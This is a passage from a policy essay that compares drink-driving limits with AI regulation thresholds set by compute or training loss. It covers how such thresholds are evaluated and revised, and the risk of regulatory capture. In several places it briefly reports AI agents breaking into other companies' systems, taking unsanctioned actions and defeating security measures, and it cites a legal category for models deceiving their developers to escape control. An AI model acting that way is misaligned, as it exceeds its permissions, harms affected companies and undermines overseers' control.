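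This is stronger evidence than any comparison of states, because a driver cannot aim for a reading just under the limit. But the study tests the effect of the penalty at the limit, not the effect of where the limit is set. If Washington lowered the limit to 0.05, drivers just over 0.05 might well reoffend less often, but the study does not show how many crashes the change would prevent. The data also cover only drivers who had already been caught, so Hansen's method cannot detect whether a limit affects people the police never stop, who are the people it is mainly supposed to influence.

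### What the AI laws' records show so far

California's act took effect in January 2026. The state's emergency services office keeps companies' incident reports confidential and will publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027. The European authorities do not have to publish the reports they receive. Outsiders therefore do not yet have an official count they could use to judge either law.

California's first count of reports may be close to zero whether or not the law made anyone safer, because most of the act's categories of critical safety incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape control, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An AI agent that breaks into another company's systems but injures nobody would usually fall outside these categories.

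The public record consists mostly of what companies have chosen to disclose, and the number of known incidents depends partly on how hard they search. The break-ins during tests that OpenAI and Anthropic described in 2026 are therefore not evidence that California's act and the European duties failed, although they happened after both had begun. A law that makes companies search harder will raise the number of known incidents at first, even if it prevents some.

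The AI laws also lack a good "before" period for comparison, because they created their incident records and their duties at the same time. The federal fatal-crash record already existed when the first states adopted the 0.08 limit.

### Comparing developers near a threshold

Applied to AI, Hansen's design would compare models just above 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP with models just below. This comparison would be weak because a company can plan a training run to stop at 9 × 10^25. Companies that do so may differ from the rest, perhaps because they care less about safety or have less money. The European Commission's power to designate models below the line would also weaken the comparison.

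Having too few models to compare is a bigger problem. Suppose that 40% of models just under a threshold have a serious incident in their first year, and that the duties imposed above it halve this to 20%. A study would need about 80 models on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With ten on each side, the chance is about one in six. The models are also not independent, since one company may have models on both sides of the threshold and use the same safety team for all of them.

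Comparing places works no better. Researchers could compare Scotland with England, but AI companies sell the same models in Europe, California and most other places. If a company improves its testing to satisfy the European Commission, its American customers benefit too, so comparing the two markets would show no effect.

Researchers could count runs of AI agents instead of counting models. If agents take unsanctioned action in 1 run in 1,000 and a rule halves that rate, about 47,000 runs before the rule and 47,000 after it would be enough to detect the change. This is feasible, since Anthropic's first search alone covered more runs than that. But all runs of a model share its faults, so if the rate falls from one model to the next, the cause may be the newer model and not the rule. To tell the effect of the rule from that of the model, researchers would still need several models from each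 period.

An archive of old models would help when data from before a limit is missing. Researchers cannot recreate the traffic of 1990, but a developer that keeps its older models can run them on a test written today. If models trained before and after the limit face identical tasks, researchers can at least see whether the models' behaviour changed. The archive cannot show how quickly a company's staff noticed a problem or what they did about it.

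A regulator could also choose some of the models it examines at random. An office that can examine only 20 of the 40 models above its threshold might always examine the ten most capable and choose the other ten at random from the remaining 30. Any later difference between those ten randomly chosen models and the 20 left out would be due to the examination or to chance. Gathering enough cases would take years, so the office would have to start early.

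### What to record from the first day

Many of the data gaps in the alcohol studies could not be filled afterwards. An AI regulator can avoid most such gaps by starting to collect data before a duty takes effect, ideally a year before.

| What to record | What went wrong for alcohol |
|---|---|
| Incidents and agent runs for each model, with the safeguards in use | Utah could adjust for miles driven, but not for how many drivers had been drinking |
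| How many runs the company searched, and how | Utah police recorded no BAC in 96.5% of crashes |
| The same data for models below the threshold | Researchers had to choose comparison states afterwards, and critics disputed the choice |
| Compute estimates, including planned totals that the company later changed | Drivers cannot aim for a reading, but companies can |
| Dates when a rule was announced, passed and enforced, and when other rules or company policies changed | California's licence law arrived six months after its 0.08 limit |
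| Inspections, requests for information and fines | Scotland's result makes sense only alongside its unchanged number of breath tests |

The regulator should also publish its main measure of success before it sees any results. NHTSA's early study of five states used 30 measures, and the agency told the public about falls of up to 40%. The 40% figure came from one measure in Vermont, where the number of fatal crashes varies a lot from year to year. An AI regulator will have even more measures to choose from, and companies, ministers and campaigners will each have reasons to prefer a different one.

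## Revising the number

Evaluating a limit is useful only if somebody can change it afterwards. When legislatures have changed alcohol limits, they have mostly lowered them, but each change took years and rarely resulted from better evidence alone.

### How American states reached 0.08

Utah and Oregon adopted a limit of 0.08 in 1983. Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) later made 0.08 one of its main demands. Restaurants, bars and beer wholesalers lobbied against it, arguing that a lower limit would punish social drinkers and do little about the heavy drinkers who cause the worst crashes.

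In 1998 the Senate voted to withhold federal highway money from states with a blood alcohol limit above 0.08, but the House never voted on the idea. Congress instead offered $500 million in grants over six years to states that adopted 0.08. In October 2000 it switched to a penalty. From October 2003, a state without a 0.08 limit would lose 2% of certain highway funds, and the share would rise by two percentage points a year to 8%. A state that changed its law by 2007 would get the money back.

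| Period | Federal pressure | States adopting 0.08 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 to mid-1998 | None | About 15 | 1 a year |
| Mid-1998 to October 2000 | Grants | A handful | Under 2 a year |
| October 2000 to August 2005 | Lost highway money | The remaining 30 or so | 6 a year |

Michigan and Wisconsin changed their limits on 30 September 2003, the day before the first penalties took effect. Minnesota was the last state to change its limit, in August 2005, 22 years after the first state did.

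New data cannot explain the jump in the last row. The auditors' review, which found the evidence for 0.08 laws inconclusive, came out in 1999, after one proposed penalty had failed and before another passed. Supporters had a figure for lives saved from the crash studies, and MADD brought them voters and bereaved parents who would testify. But most states lowered their limits only when keeping the old one would cost them money.

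### The campaigns for 0.05

The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, recommended in May 2013 that every state adopt a blood alcohol limit of 0.05 or lower, noting that more than 100 countries had already done so. The board can only make recommendations, and Congress did not tie any funding to the lower limit.

The American Beverage Institute, which represents restaurants that serve alcohol, called the recommendation ludicrous. It argued that a woman of 120 pounds (about 55 kg) could reach 0.05 after little more than one drink. Widmark's equation gives about 1.4 standard American drinks in an hour, so the claim is roughly right. After two drinks in an hour she would be at about 0.078, which is a crime only under the new limit. Restaurants had reason to worry about customers like her, since many people have two glasses of wine with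 dinner.

Utah's legislature passed a 0.05 limit in March 2017. The American Beverage Institute bought newspaper advertisements that warned tourists to "come for vacation, leave on probation". Legislators kept the limit, which took effect nearly two years after it passed. The limit was easier to pass in Utah than it would have been in most states, because a majority of Utah's legislators belong to a church that forbids alcohol. Legislators in several other states proposed the same limit in the following years, without success.

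The argument has lasted longer in England and Wales, where the government proposed a cut from 0.08 to 0.05 in 1998 and later dropped it. A review led by the lawyer Sir Peter North recommended the same cut in 2010, but ministers rejected it the next year in favour of tougher enforcement. In January 2026 the government opened a consultation on the change as part of a new road safety strategy, and pubs again objected. By December the government had not changed the limit, which dates from 1967.

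The Road Traffic Act 1988 lets ministers change the drink-drive limit through regulations approved by both Houses of Parliament, without a new act. Scottish ministers gained the same power in 2012 and used it two years later. Legal procedure was never the obstacle to revising the limit, but a quick procedure only helps if the government is willing to use it.

### Why an AI number ages by itself

A driver at 0.08 today is about as impaired as a driver at 0.08 was in Grand Rapids in 1962, so an alcohol limit left unchanged for 50 years still marks about the same level of impairment, even if voters have become less tolerant of the risk. But models at a fixed compute threshold become more capable over time, because developers keep getting more ability out of each operation.

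Patel and Han measured part of this change in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They trained small models with different combinations of the two, such as an old recipe with new text. They compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy tests rather than by loss, because the training texts differed.

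At a fixed computing budget, switching from 2019 text to 2025 text improved models as much as 12 times the compute would have, and switching to the 2025 training recipe improved them as much as 3.7 times the compute. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or a doubling every 13 months. The largest models in the experiment used 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of the American threshold. The experiment also left out reinforcement learning and anything that companies keep secret, so the leading companies may well have gained more. The estimate in other research is a doubling about every nine months.

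The American threshold was set at 10^26 FLOP in October 2023. A model that needed that much training compute then would now need about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP at the slower of these two rates and about 6 × 10^24 at the faster one.

Evidence from inside a company points the same way. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish posted on X that most of this year's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. According to backslashN's Shortform (2026), a LessWrong post, he clarified that the figure already includes reinforcement learning, so counting it does not push those models over the American threshold. A commenter there noted that "most" leaves room for the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, to exceed 10^26.

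IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's act. Since June it has recommended 10^25 for large developers, which is within the range the efficiency estimates give. McCandlish also argued that relying on 10^26 alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules.

He expected the lower number to affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, though this is a guess, since it can't see their figures. Still, a company that asks for a rule covering more of its own models is more believable than one that asks for an exemption.

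In his December article, Kaplan went further, as 机器之心 reports. He thought that a developer might stay at the frontier indefinitely without any single training run above 10^26, even with no limit on the pace of its research. Compute would still be vital for experiments and synthetic data, but the size of one training run would no longer show who was ahead. If so, lowering the number to 10^25 would help only for a while. Treaties that rely on watching large computing clusters would also be weaker, because a dangerous model might need only a cluster too small to attract attention.

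### The count of models above the line

Efficiency gains let capable models fall below a threshold, while growth in spending pushes more models over it. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will exceed such a threshold. They projected the world's total AI compute, assumed that developers would use 30% to 40% of it to train models for release, and divided that amount among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023.

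Their figures for 2023 show how the last step works. The largest model used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and all models within a factor of ten of that size together used about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. That is enough for two models of the largest size or 24 of the smallest, so the forecast depends heavily on how big the largest run is.

| Threshold | Models above it, April 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% interval |
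|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

An increase from 30 models to 165 would add about 37 models a year on average, with more in the later years. A hypothetical office that can examine 20 models a year would fall behind at once.

Some models in the count would not come under the European rules, because their developers won't sell in Europe or because the models only make images or video. But the count also leaves out companies that modify other developers' models and may take on duties of their own.

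The forecast is hard to check against what has happened since, because developers keep their compute totals secret. The April 2026 report that tens of models would soon pass the European line fits the forecast. McCandlish's statement fits the second row less well. The forecast assumes that developers will keep putting most of their training compute into models near the largest size. If the most efficient company is making leading models below 10^26, the number of models above that line could end up well under 81, while the number of equally capable models keeps growing.

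The Commission had not changed its threshold of 10^25 as of December 2026. Researchers who studied the threshold for the Commission's own research centre have advised raising it to 10^26. Anthropic has advised American lawmakers to lower theirs from 10^26 to 10^25. The researchers wanted a list of models short enough for officials to examine properly, and Anthropic wanted the threshold to cover models that are already dangerous. Nobody can tell whether a threshold has become too high or too low until the legislature decides which purpose it serves.

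### How long a cap on loss would last

Thresholds based on other quantities also become outdated. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published pretraining losses. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

A cap set 0.05 below the loss of the best current model would take a developer 27 months to reach if loss fell by 0.022 a year, and four months if it fell by 0.156 a year. 机器之心 gives METR's range for the speed-up as four to ten times, which adds two rows to the table. The remaining row uses the average fall from GPT-3.5, at about 0.99 in 2022, to GPT-6.2 Astra, at 0.761 in November 2026.

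| Pace of the fall in loss | Fall per year | Time until developers reach the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Rate before February 2026 | 0.022 | 27 months |
| Average over the four years | 0.057 | 10 months |
| Four times the early rate | 0.088 | 7 months |
| Rate since February 2026 | 0.156 | 4 months |
| Ten times the early rate | 0.22 | 3 months |

The rule would also have to specify whether the "best current model" can be an unreleased one. A cap 0.05 below the best released model would be at 0.711, only 0.021 below an unreleased OpenAI model at 0.732. At the recent pace, OpenAI would reach that cap in about seven weeks.

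### Whether the faster pace will last

The main objection to projecting the recent rate forward is that it may reflect a backlog of improvements released at once. OpenAI is widely thought to have failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. In gw's Shortform (2026), a LessWrong user recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model of around March 2026 as two years of research bearing fruit at once. METR's line bends at almost exactly that time. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the saved-up improvements together, and then had spare computing power for a couple of quick increases in scale. The post argues that METR should have treated this as the default explanation, though it doesn't claim certainty.

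If this account is right, the fall should slow down, because a backlog can be cleared only once. Ten months of data from one company aren't enough to test that. Anthropic's curve helps a little, because 机器之心 gives its values from the first Claude onwards. Its units differ from OpenAI's, so only changes of pace are comparable.

| Period | Models | Fall in Anthropic's loss | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
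| March 2023 to February 2025 | Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.313 to 0.279 | 0.018 |
| February 2025 to April 2026 | To Mythos Preview | 0.279 to 0.250 | 0.025 |
| April to September or November 2026 | To Fable 5.2, released models only | 0.250 to 0.237 | 0.031 or 0.022 |
| April to November 2026 | To the best internal model | 0.250 to 0.225 | 0.043 |

The third row has two figures because 机器之心 dates Fable 5.2 to September, while Anthropic announced it on 9 November. 机器之心 describes Anthropic's curve as turning sharply steeper in 2026, but the pace rose by about a quarter at most among released models. It roughly doubled when the internal model is included, though that comparison favours a larger speed-up because it starts from a model's release date and ends with a model not yet released. Neither row has a sevenfold jump, which supports the view that much of OpenAI's jump was its own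 recovery.

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's graph could be an artefact of how the company measured it. thezvi doubts this, but says OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens, introduced with GPT-4o in 2024. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would hide some progress before 2026 and make the later fall look more dramatic. The change could not by itself explain a bend in February 2026.

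Another problem is that progress in loss and ability sped up at different times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. The loss of OpenAI's models barely changed in that period. thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar losses. A cap set 0.05 below GPT-4's loss would therefore have restrained nobody during the rise of reasoning models, and a regulator reviewing it in 2025 would have concluded that there was plenty of room left.

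There is also reason to expect the faster pace to continue. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing. But companies can choose to slow down. 机器之心 reports that Amodei has postponed pretraining Anthropic's next frontier model by at least six weeks.

A regulator has to work within this range but does not have to decide which account is right. If revising a cap takes six months and the fast rate holds, loss falls by 0.078 in that time. Models would then reach a cap set only 0.05 below the best model's current loss before officials could finish changing it. Officials would have to either start the next revision before the current cap took effect or set the cap lower, which would allow more progress without a check.

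### Ways to change the number

| Mechanism | Example | Time to a new number | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| New statute | American alcohol limits | A year or more, often decades | Staleness |
| Delegated act | European Union's 10^25 | Three to six months after officials decide | Staleness, or capture by industry |
| Yearly recommendation | California's 10^26 | A year, then a new statute | Staleness |
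| Regular adjustment by an agency | California's proposed cap on self-improvement | Three months | Uncertainty for developers, capture |
| Number tied to the frontier | Proposed by researchers | Automatic | Uncertainty for developers |
| Expiry date | Michigan's 0.08 limit | Fixed in advance | The limit lapses |

**A new statute** has the most public support and takes the longest. According to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026), a California bill normally takes effect the January after it passes, and taking effect sooner requires a two-thirds vote or special powers. A bill introduced in December 2026 would therefore usually apply from January 2028. At OpenAI's recent pace, loss would fall by about 0.17 between those dates, more than three times the 0.05 margin of the invented cap.

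In 2000 Congress used money to make states tighten their alcohol limits, but the Justice Department now has a task force that targets state AI laws, including California's.

A delegated act lets the European Commission change the number without passing a new law. The Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, and can extend that to six. The Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to amend the threshold. It sets no deadline, so the Commission can leave the figure unchanged for as long as it judges a change unnecessary. British ministers had a comparable power over the alcohol limit and did not use it for decades.

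Regulatory capture is a danger because officials depend on the companies for the facts. Outsiders learned that the 10^26 threshold was missing most of this year's Claude models when Anthropic chose to tell them. A company that wanted the threshold left unchanged could have kept quiet. The pool of experts is also small. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out California's act, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the state office that receives incident reports. Nothing suggests that any of them slanted their advice, but a regulator will struggle to find advisers with no such ties.

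California compromised on yearly recommendations. A July 2025 version of its bill would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation. Under the final act, the Department of Technology recommends changes each year, and they take effect only if the legislature passes them. Ziosi describes the act as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and a yearly review suits that purpose. But the review is a slow way to keep a number current, because it adds a year of study to the time needed to pass a statute.

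Incidents can prompt officials to act much sooner than scheduled reviews do. After the summer's break-ins, the governor signed State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September. It cited apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI and agents that had defeated security measures. The recommendations released two months later include state safety standards, emergency shutdown powers and a power to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). By early December the attorney general and a state senator had introduced a bill with what CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) calls "speed limits". Officials responded to the incidents within five months, while MADD needed many years to get comparable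 action, though the legislature has yet to vote and the 10^26 threshold has not changed.

**Regular adjustment by an agency** is part of that bill. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving companies may spend on AI that improves itself, and the state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter. Quarterly changes could keep up with any rate in the table of loss. But a large training run takes months to plan and carry out, so a company might start one under one cap and finish it under another. Negotiating with the same officials four times a year would also give the companies many chances to wear them down.

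**A number tied to the frontier** would adjust automatically as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning tested a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, though the 90% interval runs from 6 to 35. The median is close to the number a modest office could examine.

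A line set at a tenth of the largest training run would make a developer's duties depend on its rivals. If the largest run uses 5 × 10^26 operations, a model trained with 6 × 10^25 is covered. If a competitor then trains one with 10^27, the line moves to 10^26 and the same model drops out, although it is no safer. A wealthy company could even raise the line for everyone with one wasteful run. The rule would also miss an efficient developer whose best models are small, which is the situation Anthropic describes. Officials could reduce the uncertainty by fixing the line for a year at a time. They could also tie it to the best capability score, which would cover efficient developers but bring in the faults of the index.

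**An expiry date** is meant to force somebody to act, but its effect depends on what happens if nobody does. When Michigan adopted a limit of 0.08 in 2003, its legislators set the limit to return to 0.10 in 2013. They extended that date twice and removed it in 2021. Each time, letting the limit lapse would have cost the state federal highway money, so even legislators who disliked 0.08 had a reason to renew it. There is no such penalty for letting an AI threshold lapse, so if it simply expired, its opponents could get rid of it by delaying the renewal.

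The drafters can choose a different default, such as halving the threshold every year unless officials publish a reason to keep it. This would roughly offset the efficiency gains that Patel and Han measured, so it would suit a threshold meant to catch models with a fixed level of ability. If the aim is to pick out the few leading models, halving would soon overwhelm the office with old ones, and the threshold would have to rise by default instead.
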